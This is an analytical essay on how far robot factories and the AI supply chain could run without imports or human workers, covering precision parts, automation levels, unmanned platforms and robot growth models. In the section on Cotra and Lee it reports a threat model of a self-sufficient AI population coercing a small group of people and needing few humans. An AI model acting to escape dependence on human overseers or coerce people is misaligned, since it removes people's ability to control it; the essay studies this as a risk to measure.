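EMAG's *Flexspline machining for harmonic reducers* explains how manufacturers make the cup. Its wall is less than a millimetre thick, so even light clamping bends it and spoils the teeth. The gear-cutting machine has to grip it from inside with a hydraulic sleeve that runs true to within 3 to 5 µm. The machine also needs carbide cutters, some custom-made. EMAG sells these machines and has a reason to stress the difficulty, but its process shows how one missing part can add a gear-cutting machine, a hydraulic sleeve, a carbide cutter and a honing machine to the list of things a factory needs. This equipment is easier to justify if it is also used to make other parts.

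The number of positions per turn an encoder must distinguish depends on which side of the gears it is on. *Transmission Error Compensation for Industrial Robots Using Fourier Series* (Bauer, Nowinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Stäubli arm that reaches 515 millimetres and returns to the same point within 0.02 millimetres. To detect a movement that small, an encoder on the shoulder joint would need about 160,000 positions per turn. Robot makers put the encoder on the motor instead, which turns about 33 times for each turn of the joint, so around 4,900 positions are enough. However, an encoder on the motor can't detect errors in the gears between the motor and the joint.

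The material of a magnet is harder to get right than its shape, because a grinding machine can easily hold a tolerance of 50 µm. Magnets get their strength from a process that grinds the alloy into a fine powder and lines up the grains in a magnetic field before heating fuses them. A motor would perform very poorly if its magnets were replaced with ordinary steel parts of exactly the same shape.

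### Plaster castings and bearings

The 1980 lunar factory would have cast most of its parts in plaster moulds. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* gives the accuracy of this process as ±100 µm over small dimensions. This 200 µm range is 25 times the tolerance for an ordinary bearing's bore and 50 times that for a class 4 bore. Errors grow with size, at 20 µm per centimetre, so a casting 6 centimetres across could be 120 µm too large or too small. A reducer cup of that diameter must not wobble by more than 5 µm.

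The NASA team expected about a tenth of the parts to need further machining, and chose a laser to do it. Under close control, the laser was accurate to about 10 µm per centimetre. On a 15-millimetre bore that is 15 µm, nearly twice the tolerance for an ordinary bearing.

The team's list of common machine parts leaves out ball bearings, gears, motors and magnets. It does include bushings, plain sleeves that a shaft slides around in. The team did not rule out conventional machine tools, so a grinder could have closed part of the gap. But the factory would then have had to copy the grinder, including its bearings.

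### How rough machines led to accurate ones

Machines can be used to build more accurate machines. Otherwise each generation would be a little worse than the last, and precision engineering could never have started. Wonders of World Engineering describes James Watt's delight at an 18-inch steam-engine cylinder that was only three-eighths of an inch (about 9.5 millimetres) out of round. That error is more than a thousand times the tolerance for a small bearing's bore, yet today's grinding machines descend from the workshops of that period.

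Engineers escaped this limit by comparing surfaces with one another. In the 1830s the English toolmaker Joseph Whitworth made flat iron plates this way, following the earlier engineer Henry Maudslay, according to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*. Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* reprints his own account of the method:

1. He machined two plates as flat as his planing tool allowed, put a thin layer of colour on one and rubbed the other over it. The colour marked only the high spots.
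2. He scraped the high spots away by hand and repeated the test until the two surfaces matched.
3. He then adjusted a third plate to match both of the others, and kept correcting all three until every pair matched.

He needed the third plate because two plates can match perfectly without being flat, if one bulges and the other is hollow. Let a, b and c be the height of the bulge in the middle of each plate, with a negative number for a hollow. Two plates match if their bulges cancel out, so all three pairs match only if

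a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

Adding the first and last equations and subtracting the middle one gives 2a = 0, so a, b and c are all zero. Suppose plate A bulges by 20 µm and a fitter scrapes B and C to match it, leaving both hollow by 20 µm. When the fitter puts B against C, they touch only around the edges, and the 40 µm gap in the middle makes the error obvious.

The equations cover bulges and hollows but not twists. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* describes three plates with the same saddle shape, in which high and low corners alternate. If the fitter always lays them together in the same orientation, each high corner meets a low one and every pair matches. Rotating one plate by 90 degrees brings the high corners together and exposes the twist. CircuitousRoot, a website about traditional machine-shop practice, calls it an oversimplification to say that three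 matching plates must be flat.

The scraper does not need to be accurate, as long as the test is more sensitive than the tool and very little metal can be removed at a time. However, the process has to be repeated many times. If the plates start with errors of 100 µm and each round of scraping halves them, getting below 1 µm takes seven rounds. With three comparisons per round, and an hour for each comparison and the scraping that follows, making three flat iron plates takes 21 hours. The plates also have to be stiff. Chest of Books' *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers* recommends ribs on the back, because a plain plate can bend under its own weight.

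*The testing of plane surfaces* explains that any one of the three finished plates can serve as the standard for making more, so a growing factory could begin with one imported plate and reuse it. The factory would still need a person or machine to do the scraping. CircuitousRoot says the finest machine slideways are still made this way. A robot with a camera could probably learn the job, since the colour shows where to cut and the arm needn't be very accurate.

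### Lapping, averaging and measurement

Bearing balls become round by a similar process, without anyone looking for the high spots. In lapping, manufacturers roll many hardened balls between two iron plates in a slurry of fine abrasive. Only the highest points in the batch touch the plates, so they wear down first, until all the balls are round and the same size. Bal-Tec's *How Precision Balls Are Made* attributes this result to "the average of errors".

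*Impeccably round and smooth* (Dilba, 2023) lists seven steps for making bearing balls at the German manufacturer Schaeffler: cutting wire, pressing it into balls, removing the excess metal, hardening, grinding, and finally two rounds of lapping. In 1883 the locksmith Friedrich Fischer made balls accurate to 20 µm with a mill based on a technique for grinding marbles. Schaeffler's balls are now accurate to a few micrometres. The improvement shows that precision can be built up from simple beginnings, but it took decades, and the modern process uses materials such as diamond powder, which have their own supply chains.

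Averaging also reduces errors inside a finished machine. If n contacts share a load and their errors are random and independent, the average error is about 1/√n of a single contact's error, or about a fifth with 25 contacts. Strain-wave gears benefit because several pairs of teeth engage at once, which, according to EMAG, also removes most of the play between them. Averaging does not reduce an error that every tooth shares, such as one from a badly made cutter.

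A factory has to detect small errors before it can correct them. Whitworth built a measuring machine in which a screw and a worm gear moved a flat metal face towards the object. One full turn of its hand wheel moved the face by 1/4,000 of an inch, and the wheel had 250 divisions, so each division moved the face by a millionth of an inch, or 0.025 µm. According to a description reproduced by Research Press, a small loose plate hung between the object and the face, and turning the wheel by one division determined whether the plate stayed up or fell. The Royal Society's *Millionth measuring machine* quotes an 1877 book that calls it a machine "for comparison" more than for simple measurement. It could show that two bars differed by a millionth of an inch, but a factory still needed a standard bar to compare against.

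Engineers can now correct some errors in software instead of making more precise parts. Bauer and colleagues put a reflector on a Stäubli robot arm and followed it with a laser tracker while each joint moved at 13 speeds in both directions. They compared the true angle of each joint with the angle its motor encoder implied. The errors repeated as the gears turned, so the team described them with a sum of waves and subtracted the predicted error from each command. This reduced the average error of the second joint by 83 per cent and of the third by 49 per cent. The second joint's contribution to the error at the tip of the arm fell from 4.74 millimetres to 0.79.

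This is a cheap way to get better work from poor gears, but the model leaves out changes in load and temperature, and the remaining error is about 100 times the tolerance for a bearing's bore. The tracker is also a precision instrument that the arm can't make. A factory might share one tracker among hundreds of robots, which would reduce the number of imports, but it would still have to import the tracker.

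### What the parts of a humanoid cost

Consultants at McKinsey estimate that the parts of a humanoid robot cost between $30,000 and $150,000. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* divides the cost as follows:

| Group | Share of parts cost | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators (motorised joints) | 40–60% | Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco and Leaderdrive for reducers; SKF for roller screws; Bosch Rexroth, Hiwin and THK for linear guides |
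| Sensors | 10–20% | ATI Industrial Automation and OnRobot for force sensors |
| Computing and control | 10–15% | Nvidia for AI modules; Elmo, Novanta and Synapticon for motor controllers |
| Structure | 5–10% | General metal and plastics manufacturers |
| Batteries | 5–10% | CATL, LG Energy Solution, Panasonic and Samsung SDI |

The frame is the easiest part for a foundry or machine shop to make, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the cost. A factory that made every structural part and bought the rest could have high closure by mass but only 5 to 10 per cent by value.

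Actuators account for more than 30 per cent of the cost of advanced robots and more than 50 per cent for some basic models without dexterous hands, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025). Adding expensive chips and sensors lowers this share, but the joints are just as hard to make.

A few firms dominate the most precise components. The industry-report publisher humanoid.guide (2026) estimates that two Japanese firms lead in reducers: Nabtesco has 65 per cent of the market for RV reducers, a heavy-duty type, and Harmonic Drive Systems has half the market for strain-wave reducers. Chinese firms are catching up in strain-wave reducers, with costs 30 to 70 per cent lower. Western firms lead in precision screws, with 47 per cent of the market. Competition makes a supplier's refusal to sell less serious for a robot maker, but it doesn't change the maker's closure ratio.

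### Shortages and rare-earth magnets

McKinsey expects the worst bottlenecks in strain-wave reducers, roller screws, compact linear guides, magnets and force sensors. Roller screws use threaded rollers to push heavy loads over short distances, and humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* assigns them mainly to knees and ankles. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* estimates that manufacturers made about 15,700 for humanoids in 2025 and had capacity for 19,000. With one screw at each knee and ankle, that capacity would supply 4,750 robots, less than half of what UBTech's Liuzhou plant can build in a year. The estimate covers only screws for humanoids, so makers of industrial screws might be able to fill some of the gap.

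McKinsey reports that China does about 69 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 per cent of the processing and refining for magnets, and that recent changes to export licensing have already made supply less stable. Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected production of Tesla's Optimus. This is the clearest case so far of a single material holding up a humanoid programme, though Tesla's other production problems make it hard to say how much delay the shortages caused.

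Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, disagrees that hardware is the main obstacle. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that humanoid robots use much the same kinds of parts as cars, that industrial arms have been precise enough for over half a century, and that capable AI could do a lot with simple actuators. He concedes that the machine tools needed to build more robots are in short supply.

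His argument is persuasive about the world economy, which already makes every part in the table and could make more. McKinsey's forecast covers how quickly suppliers can expand, and its advice is for companies that might profit from expanding. None of this shows what one factory could make if its suppliers stopped delivering. For example, McKinsey considers ordinary bearings a low supply risk because the car industry buys them in huge numbers, yet Bal-Tec notes that very few plants in the world make the balls.

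### Designing the part away

One of the NASA team's rules for designers was to ask for no more accuracy than a part needs. A factory can go further by choosing a different mechanism. The humanoid in *X2-N* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses planetary gears, in which small gears roll around a central one. Their reduction ratios range from 16 to 72, lower than those of many strain-wave drives. The joints have so little friction that their torque can be calculated from the motor current, so the robot needs no separate torque sensors.

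This removes the thin steel cup and an expensive sensor, but not the need for precise gears. EMAG's *Precision components for humanoid robots* gives planetary gears for humanoids a quality class of 5 to 4, and strain-wave cups are class 4. Less precise gears would have more play. Each sixtieth of a degree of play in a shoulder lets a hand half a metre from the joint move by about 0.15 millimetres, which matters little for carrying boxes but a great deal for fitting bearings.

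Cycloidal reducers, which use a wobbling disc instead of a flexible cup, are another option. McKinsey considers them easier to mass-produce. Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* found seven patents on them from Figure, which may be hedging against a shortage of strain-wave drives. The first two joints of Bauer and colleagues' arm use cycloidal gears, so software can recover some of the accuracy that a cheaper version might lose.

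Plain bushings can replace many rolling bearings, but they produce more friction and heat and need constant lubrication. Motors can also be built without rare earths. Induction motors create their magnetic field with current, and other motors use ferrite magnets made mostly of iron oxide. Ferrite's field is roughly a third as strong as a rare-earth magnet's, so a motor of the same basic design needs about three times the volume for the same torque. In a walking robot, the extra weight in the arms and legs requires larger motors at the shoulders and hips. A machine tool bolted to the floor doesn't have this problem. Evidence Engineering reports that the household appliance makers Gree, LG and Midea hold most of the patents on rare-earth-free motors, and it found no visible actuator patents from Tesla matching the company's public claims about such motors.

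According to the NASA appendix, tungsten carbide tools quadrupled cutting speeds after 1929, to between 100 and 200 metres a minute. A factory that went back to cheaper steel tools would need about four times as many machine hours for the same cuts, and might fail the throughput closure test even though it could make every part. Ceramic tools can cut faster than carbide and are made from more common materials, but they chip more easily.

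The parts a factory still has to import don't all limit it in the same way. Freitas and Merkle's example of a safeguard based on an outside supply is engineered gut bacteria, which die within 72 hours without a chemical they can't make. A robot cut off from magnet suppliers would keep working, because its magnets can last for many years, but its factory couldn't build more robots of that design once its stock of magnets ran out. Carbide cutters can wear out after about an hour of continuous cutting, so a factory without new ones would soon have trouble even making spare parts.

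## Counting the people the system still needs

A factory with every part in stock still stops if its staff don't come to work. Human work is an input, like steel or bearings, and an assessor can measure it the same way, by recording how much of each kind of work the system uses and how long it can run without any.

### Output without people

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three levels of automation by asking how an industry's output would change if everyone in it stopped working. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines can produce any output without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy. Anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use only computers, because a human partner could at best agree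 with every move.

Take an invented mine that normally produces 100 tons an hour:

| Level | Tons an hour without people | Tons an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Below adequacy | 0 | 40 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 30 |
| Parity | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 110 | 20 |

In the first row, output falls by 100 per cent without the people and by 60 per cent without the AI. The losses add up to more than 100 per cent because people and machines depend on each other.

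Cotra's own definition of fully automated AI research is somewhat stricter than parity. It requires that progress at the leading company would slow by less than 25 per cent if the company fired all its technical staff. She calls the 25 per cent threshold arbitrary.

The test also needs a time limit. Cotra thinks that if AI agents took over all AI research today, they would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. The loss of progress might be small after a day and total after two months, so an assessor should report it for several periods, such as a day, a month and a year. AI systems could also become adequate without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its work over to systems that could barely do it.

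### Driverless trucks at an iron-ore mine

Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine in Western Australia has more than 50 driverless trucks. BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* reports that staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, supervise them, with roughly one controller for every 25 trucks. Around 400 people are still on site at any one time. Putting a driver in each of 50 trucks would raise that to about 450, so driverless trucks have reduced the number on site by only about a ninth.

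The mine may be close to supremacy in driving. Rio Tinto's head of operations in the region estimates that automation has raised productivity by about 15 per cent, partly because the trucks don't stop for breaks or shift changes. But people still operate the excavators and loaders. Without these operators, output would fall to zero soon after the trucks delivered their last loads, whereas without the driverless trucks, the few trucks that still have drivers could move some ore. The mine as a whole is therefore below adequacy.

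Figures for automated trucks are a poor guide to how many people a mine needs. When the BBC visited, 84 per cent of Rio Tinto's trucks in the region were driverless. Evans reports in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* that the share is more than 90 per cent in 2026, and that the Roy Hill mine has converted all 78 of its trucks. Trucks were a good first choice for automation because they repeat the same routes in a controlled area. Drilling, blasting and maintenance are less predictable, and a mining researcher Evans interviewed expects underground mines to remain only partly autonomous for the foreseeable future.

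Even at Greater Nammuldi, rough roads stopped a couple of trucks during the BBC's tour. Elsewhere in Rio Tinto's network, a driverless train hit the back of a broken-down train. Workers repairing the front of the stationary train got clear in time. The railway ran mostly without drivers, but it still needed people to go out and repair trains that broke down.

### From tens of millions of people to thousands

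Cotra proposes studying automation at TSMC and across the whole chain that produces AI, including power stations, mines and the factories that equip chip plants. In a discussion of the idea with Lee, she wanted to know how many people could die today without affecting existing AI systems, and to track that number over time. She guessed that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. Lee agreed, but neither offered a calculation.

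She thinks it matters greatly whether an AI still needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. An AI that depended on tens of millions of people would have to keep much of an economy working for it. If it needed only thousands, or hundreds, it might manage with a small group that it had coerced or that had joined it willingly.

This is a good reason to track the number, but a headcount doesn't show where people work or how easily they could be replaced. A thousand people would be easier to control at one guarded site than spread across a thousand mines. If only 500 engineers can repair a certain machine, the AI needs those particular engineers, and they could stop the whole chain by refusing to work, whereas the AI could recruit almost anyone to carry boxes.

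### The last one per cent of a job

Lee doubts the number will fall to thousands soon. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines, hire a person for the rest, and then expand production using both. A robot bolted to the floor can do most of the work if someone sets a box of parts beside it, and it is cheaper and easier to repair than a humanoid that could fetch the box.

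The remaining work is also spread across the world. Lee's examples include climbing poles to replace fibre-optic cables and crawling through narrow spaces to connect them. If the chain needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the work its machines can't.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a chain has 10,000 sites with 200 workers each, or 2 million people. Automating 99 per cent of the work leaves enough for 20,000 full-time jobs. But if every site must have one person on hand at all hours, each site needs 168 hours of cover a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and the chain needs 42,000 people. If every site must have three trades on hand at all hours, the chain needs 126,000. If the industry then builds ten times as many sites, the total rises to 1.26 million.

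Reliability also affects how many people the system needs. Lee imagines a humanoid that goes back to the factory every week because its elbow motor has worn out. If 1,000 robots each fail once a week and each repair takes a technician four hours, they need 100 full-time technicians. If they fail once a year, they need two. Robots could eventually do these repairs, but they would need repairs too.

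### How long an oil platform runs unattended

Lee's argument is strongest for sites that need someone present all the time. If a site can run unattended for months, one travelling crew can look after many sites. Some of the best data on this come from the oil industry, which has used unmanned platforms for decades because it is expensive to keep people at sea.

Ramboll's *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (2016), a study for the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, divides these platforms into five types. A wellhead platform holds the tops of oil or gas wells and usually pipes their output to a larger installation.

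| Type of platform | Time designed to run alone | Typical time between visits | Maintenance hours on board each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, with processing equipment | 1–5 weeks | About a day to a week | No figure |
| Simple, with a helicopter deck | 2–3 weeks | 2–4 weeks | 5,000–6,000 |
| Simple, without a helicopter deck | 3–5 weeks | 3–5 weeks | 1,500–3,000 |
| Minimal, without a crane | 6 months to 2 years | 6 months to 2 years, in theory | Under 500, in theory |
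| One or two wells on a small deck | No figure | A few days to 2 weeks | No figure |

The hours exclude work on the wells. If one person works 1,800 hours a year, the second type needs about three full-time workers and the fourth needs less than a third of one worker's time. Platforms of the third and fourth types are available 95 to 99.5 per cent of the time, so infrequent visits don't necessarily mean low output.

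Designers achieved this mainly by leaving equipment out. They chose materials that hardly corrode, avoided anything that needs regular inspection, and made parts easy to replace as complete modules. Ramboll names diesel engines and hydraulic systems as causes of downtime. A robot factory can't leave out most of its moving machinery, so it would probably resemble the complex platforms more than the minimal ones.

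The amount of work needed also depends on a platform's age and size. New platforms of the third type, with only a few wells, took 567 to 713 hours of work a year, while mature ones with ten wells take 1,500 to 3,000. An audit of a new factory could therefore underestimate the upkeep the factory will need later.

The number of visits is an imperfect measure of how much a platform needs people. The platforms in the last row have the least equipment, but crews visit them often because they are close to shore and easy to reach by boat. Some could presumably run alone for longer. Designers can also underestimate the need for visits. JPT, a petroleum-engineering magazine, reports that unmanned platforms have needed more maintenance visits than expected.

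The Norwegian company Equinor planned only one or two maintenance campaigns a year for its Oseberg H platform, which has no toilet, according to Equinor's *Production start at Oseberg Vestflanken 2* (2018). People in a control room on another platform operate it remotely. Havtil, the Norwegian safety regulator, reports that crews still cross from a service vessel for maintenance, inspection and work on the wells. Counting only the people aboard would give zero for most of the year and leave out the operators in the control room.

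The headcount depends heavily on the time between visits. Suppose each of the 10,000 sites in the earlier example needs a crew of six for three days, including travel, and each person works 220 days a year. If crews visit every three weeks, the chain needs about 14,000 people. If they visit once a year, it needs about 800. Better reliability could therefore reduce the headcount to the level that worries Cotra, even if no robot learned to do repairs.

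These totals cover only the people who run the sites. A system that copies itself also has to replace the people who build them. Munin, a Norwegian platform due to be finished in 2027, will process oil and gas without a permanent crew. Its builder, Aibel, calls it the first processing platform on the Norwegian shelf designed that way from the start. The contract to build it still provides work for about 2,000 people in Norway and Thailand, according to Offshore.

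### Two forecasts and what would change them

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years, and wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that one might exist within five. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Much of the gap comes from how much each of them expects intelligence to achieve. Cotra believes AI holds humanoid robots back more than their bodies do. She expects AI research to pass through her three levels first, and she expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data than current ones need. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she suggested that AI systems better than any human expert at remote work could direct people to build robots, and that the robots might take over the whole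 chain within a year or two. She also thinks AI could skip humanoids by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

Lee expects that even after someone builds a humanoid with all the abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to make hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones. He bases this on robots that companies have already tried to sell. Six years before the conversation, he saw small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't, though their maker has grown a great deal. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly about ten years ago, and it proved very hard to predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

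The mines fit Lee's expectations so far. Rio Tinto began introducing automation in the region in the late 2000s and still has hundreds of people working at one site. This is only weak evidence against Cotra, because her forecast depends on general-purpose AI, which the mines' automated trucks don't have.

Cotra would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if, over the next two or three years, general-purpose robotics stagnated or machines of any kind failed to take over more tasks in the AI production chain. She would like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots companies are making.

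Lee would shorten his timeline if humanoids improved faster than he expects in number, ability, cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in numbers would matter to him even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. But if robotics advanced rapidly with few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people will keep an essential role. A chip plant full of new specialised robots could therefore strengthen Cotra's confidence and leave Lee's unchanged. Recording how many people the plant still needs would help show which of them had interpreted it correctly.

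### How to make the count

An assessor could carry out Cotra's proposal one site at a time:

1. State how much computing the chain must sustain, and whether it must also grow. Without this, a smaller headcount could just mean a smaller AI population.
2. List every site in the chain, including mines, ports, power lines and repair depots.
3. Record the hours people spend on each task, including contractors and staff who work remotely.
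4. Separate physical work from supervision. For each physical task, note whether an untrained person could do it with an AI giving directions through an earpiece.
5. Log every visit and intervention, then let the site run unattended, where this is safe, until output falls below an agreed level. Crews shouldn't stock up specially beforehand.

For power stations and other places where such a trial would be dangerous, the assessor could study periods when storms or strikes kept people away. The fourth step distinguishes a chain that needs experts from one that needs only willing people without expertise. Lee expects a chain without experts to be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he thinks it would need tens of millions of people.

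Many sites also serve other industries. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, asked how anyone could separate the AI chain from the rest of the economy. Suppose a quartz mine employs 200 people and sells 5 per cent of its output to chipmakers. A proportional count assigns ten of the workers to AI, which is useful for estimating the cost of labour. But the mine might need 150 people to operate at all, and that figure is more useful for judging dependence. Workers also need support. When a plane fault cancelled a flight out of Greater Nammuldi, the mine had to feed and house 150 extra people.

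*Explosive growth from substitution*, a LessWrong post, proposes a related measure, labour's share of costs throughout the AI supply chain. Its author knew of no serious estimate, but thought that different researchers could each estimate one link. FRED's *Labor Share for Manufacturing* partly covers chips, with annual figures for American makers of semiconductors and other electronic components from 1987, when labour accounted for 36.5 per cent of costs, to 2023. But cost share is an imperfect measure of how much a plant needs people. It would fall if machinery became more expensive, even if no workers left, and a plant that spent only 1 per cent of its budget on staff might still stop without them.

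The number of workers needed is rising in at least one link of the supply chain. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the United States will need about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030. Of these, 207,000 would do specialised transmission and distribution work that takes three to four years to learn. CSIS's *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?* analyses AI data centres and estimates a need for 140,000 electricians, welders and other construction workers. These forecasts mostly reflect expansion, so they don't show how many people are needed to keep the existing system running.

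An assessor should therefore report the number of people needed for upkeep and for construction separately, and divide each number by the computing capacity it supports. If capacity grew tenfold while the maintenance staff doubled, the total would move away from Cotra's danger zone, even though each unit of computing would need only a fifth as many maintenance workers.

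## How fast a partly closed system can grow

The hypothetical robot cell from the closure calculations makes 94 per cent of its own mass and needs 60 kilograms of imports for each copy. The number of copies it could make also depends on how much it can import and how quickly, so a closure ratio alone is a poor guide to danger.

### A stock of parts or a steady supply

Suppose the cell's suppliers stop delivering and leave it with 6,000 kilograms of parts. The stock allows

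6,000 ÷ 60 = 100 copies

If engineers redesign the cell so that each copy needs only 30 kilograms of imports, closure by mass rises from 94 to 97 per cent, and the same stock is enough for 200 copies.

If every cell copies itself once a year, the first hundred copies take about 6.7 years and the extra hundred take one more year. Halving the imports therefore delays the end of growth by only one doubling time. If the cells copied themselves every month instead, they would use up the original stock in under seven months.

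A steady supply of 600 kilograms a year allows ten copies a year, however many cells there are. The number of cells can double each year until there are about ten, but after that growth is linear. Going from 10 cells to 20 takes one year, and going from 100 to 200 would take ten. If each cell wears out after ten years, the total never passes 100, because by then the ten new cells each year only replace those that wear out.

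A partly closed system can keep growing exponentially if its suppliers expand along with it. RepRap printers multiplied quickly because shops kept selling motors and rods, even though the Darwin model made less than a tenth of its own mass. The robot cell makes 94 per cent of its own mass, but it would stop at 100 copies if nobody restocked it.

A plan for factories on the Moon and in orbit, in *Space Solar Power Review Vol 12 Num 3&4*, shows how quickly the demand for imports can rise. It assumes that 10 per cent of each copy's mass comes from Earth and that the number of lunar factories doubles every three months, so the tonnage that rockets must deliver also doubles with every generation. Each copy needs 2.5 tons of imports, which comes to 317.5 tons for 127 copies. The first delivery, of 43 tons, is enough for the 15 copies made in the first year, but the 64 copies in the last generation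 need 160 tons within three months.

### The scarcest part

These calculations treat imports as interchangeable, but a cell can't use a spare bearing as a computer. For each imported part, divide the stock by the amount that one copy needs. The lowest result is the number of copies the cell can make:

copies = the smallest value of (stock of part i ÷ amount of part i per copy)

Suppose the 6,000 kilograms consist of the following:

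| Import | Needed per copy | In stock | Copies it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 30 kg | 3,300 kg | 110 |
| Bearings and screws | 18 kg | 1,980 kg | 110 |
| Cables and sensors | 10 kg | 700 kg | 70 |
| Control computers | 2 kg | 20 kg | 10 |
| **Total** | **60 kg** | **6,000 kg** | **10** |

The cell makes ten copies and then stops, with 5,400 kilograms of parts still on the shelves. If it could make its own motors, closure by mass would rise from 94 to 97 per cent, but it would still make only ten copies. Making its own control computers instead would raise closure only to 94.2 per cent, but the cell would make 70 copies.

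The same applies to energy and information, as *Feasibility*, a section of the 1980 NASA report, points out. The rule is strict only where no substitute exists. If one computer can run two cells at half speed, the stock in the table allows more copies, although each works more slowly. An assessor should therefore check what the system could do without a part before treating that part as the limit.

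### Doubling time and von Neumann's growth model

When nothing runs short, the most useful measure of growth is the doubling time, the time a system takes to double its productive machinery. If a system starts with N₀ machines and doubles every D years, then after t years it has

N = N₀ × 2^(t/D)

Ten doublings multiply the machinery about a thousandfold. Economists often use a continuous growth rate, g, instead of a doubling time, D. The two are related by D = 0.69 ÷ g, so a growth rate of 0.69 a year means doubling every year.

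The doubling time of a system is harder to find when many industries supply one another. Von Neumann (1945) showed how to find it in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*. In his model, industries make goods mainly from other goods, often in circles, as when steel goes into machines and machines make steel. The model consists only of processes, each of which turns some goods into others over a fixed period. It doesn't separate producers from consumers, as Peskin (2019) explains in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*.

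An invented economy has only machines and steel. In a year, a machine can either make three tons of steel or use two tons to build another machine. Machines don't wear out. The economy starts with 200 machines and 200 tons of steel.

1. Half the machines use all the steel to build 100 more machines.
2. The other half make 300 tons of new steel.
3. The economy now has 300 machines and 300 tons of steel. Both have grown by 50 per cent, so it can repeat the same pattern on a larger scale, and the year after that it has 450 of each.

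This economy doubles about every 1.7 years. If it had started with only 40 tons of steel, it could have built 20 machines in the first year, and its machinery would have grown by 10 per cent instead of 50. An economy with the wrong mix of goods has to correct the mix before it can grow at full speed.

In the general case, each good's growth ratio is the amount at the end of the period divided by the amount in use at the start. The good with the lowest ratio limits the growth of the whole economy. Von Neumann's maximum growth rate comes from the mix of processes that makes this lowest ratio as high as possible. This is a version of the scarcest-part rule for an economy that makes its own parts.

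In the model, the robot cell's maximum sustained growth rate without suppliers is zero, because no process in the cell makes control computers and their number can never rise. The rate would still be zero at 99 per cent closure if the cell still could not make the computers.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, estimates how fast a complete robot economy could grow. They expect AI to first raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. Robots would then take over the physical work and start making more robots.

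They estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first divides the value of a factory's equipment and buildings by the value it adds in a year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. (The note prints billions instead of trillions, but the ratio is the same.) They expect better management by AI to shorten this by a factor of two to four, and they think the gain from working around the clock would outweigh the cost of labour, so they estimate a year or less.

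The second method asks how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot would do six times as much, because it works day and night and an expert AI directs it. At $100,000 per robot, the payback time is

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 5 months

But that price covers only a small share of the factory that made the robot, and a population doubling every few months would constantly need new factories. Including their cost raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper design and management lower it to about one. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight. Their conclusion varies within the note, from about a year to "a few years".

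Davidson and Hadshar then consider how growth might speed up. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories can make them twice as fast. In other industries, costs tend to halve after production has doubled a certain number of times. They use that record to guess that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

This assumption matters more than the starting figure. They estimate that the Earth has enough sunlight for 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as existing factories had produced. Reaching that number would take about 30 doublings, or 30 years at a constant one-year doubling time. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months, the next three nine months, and so on, for a total of about six years.

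Such a series can't speed up forever. Davidson and Hadshar put the limit at doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison is too favorable to machines, since both animals eat food that other organisms have made, while robots would have to start from ore. Davidson and Hadshar also concede that one slow-improving kind of machinery could hold back all the others. They had no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper, so their initial estimate is much better supported than the later speed-up.

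### Binder's calculation from 402 industries

Binder replaces the single ratio for manufacturing with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. His August 2026 article uses the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and data on the equipment and buildings each industry needs. He assumes that AI can do all human work but that technology otherwise stays the same.

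The method, which he sets out in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, starts from a balance. An economy that consumes nothing can use its output in only three ways: as materials for other industries, as replacements for worn-out equipment, and as new equipment. If x is the list of every industry's output,

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

For each dollar of output, A gives the materials an industry uses, D the equipment it has to replace each year, and K the equipment and buildings it needs. Every industry grows at the same rate g, and a computer finds the one mix of industries that can sustain the highest g.

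Suppose there is a single industry, where each dollar of annual output uses up 40 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and takes 70 cents of equipment to produce. That leaves 50 cents for new equipment, so the growth rate g is 0.50 ÷ 0.70, or 0.71 a year, and output doubles in just under a year.

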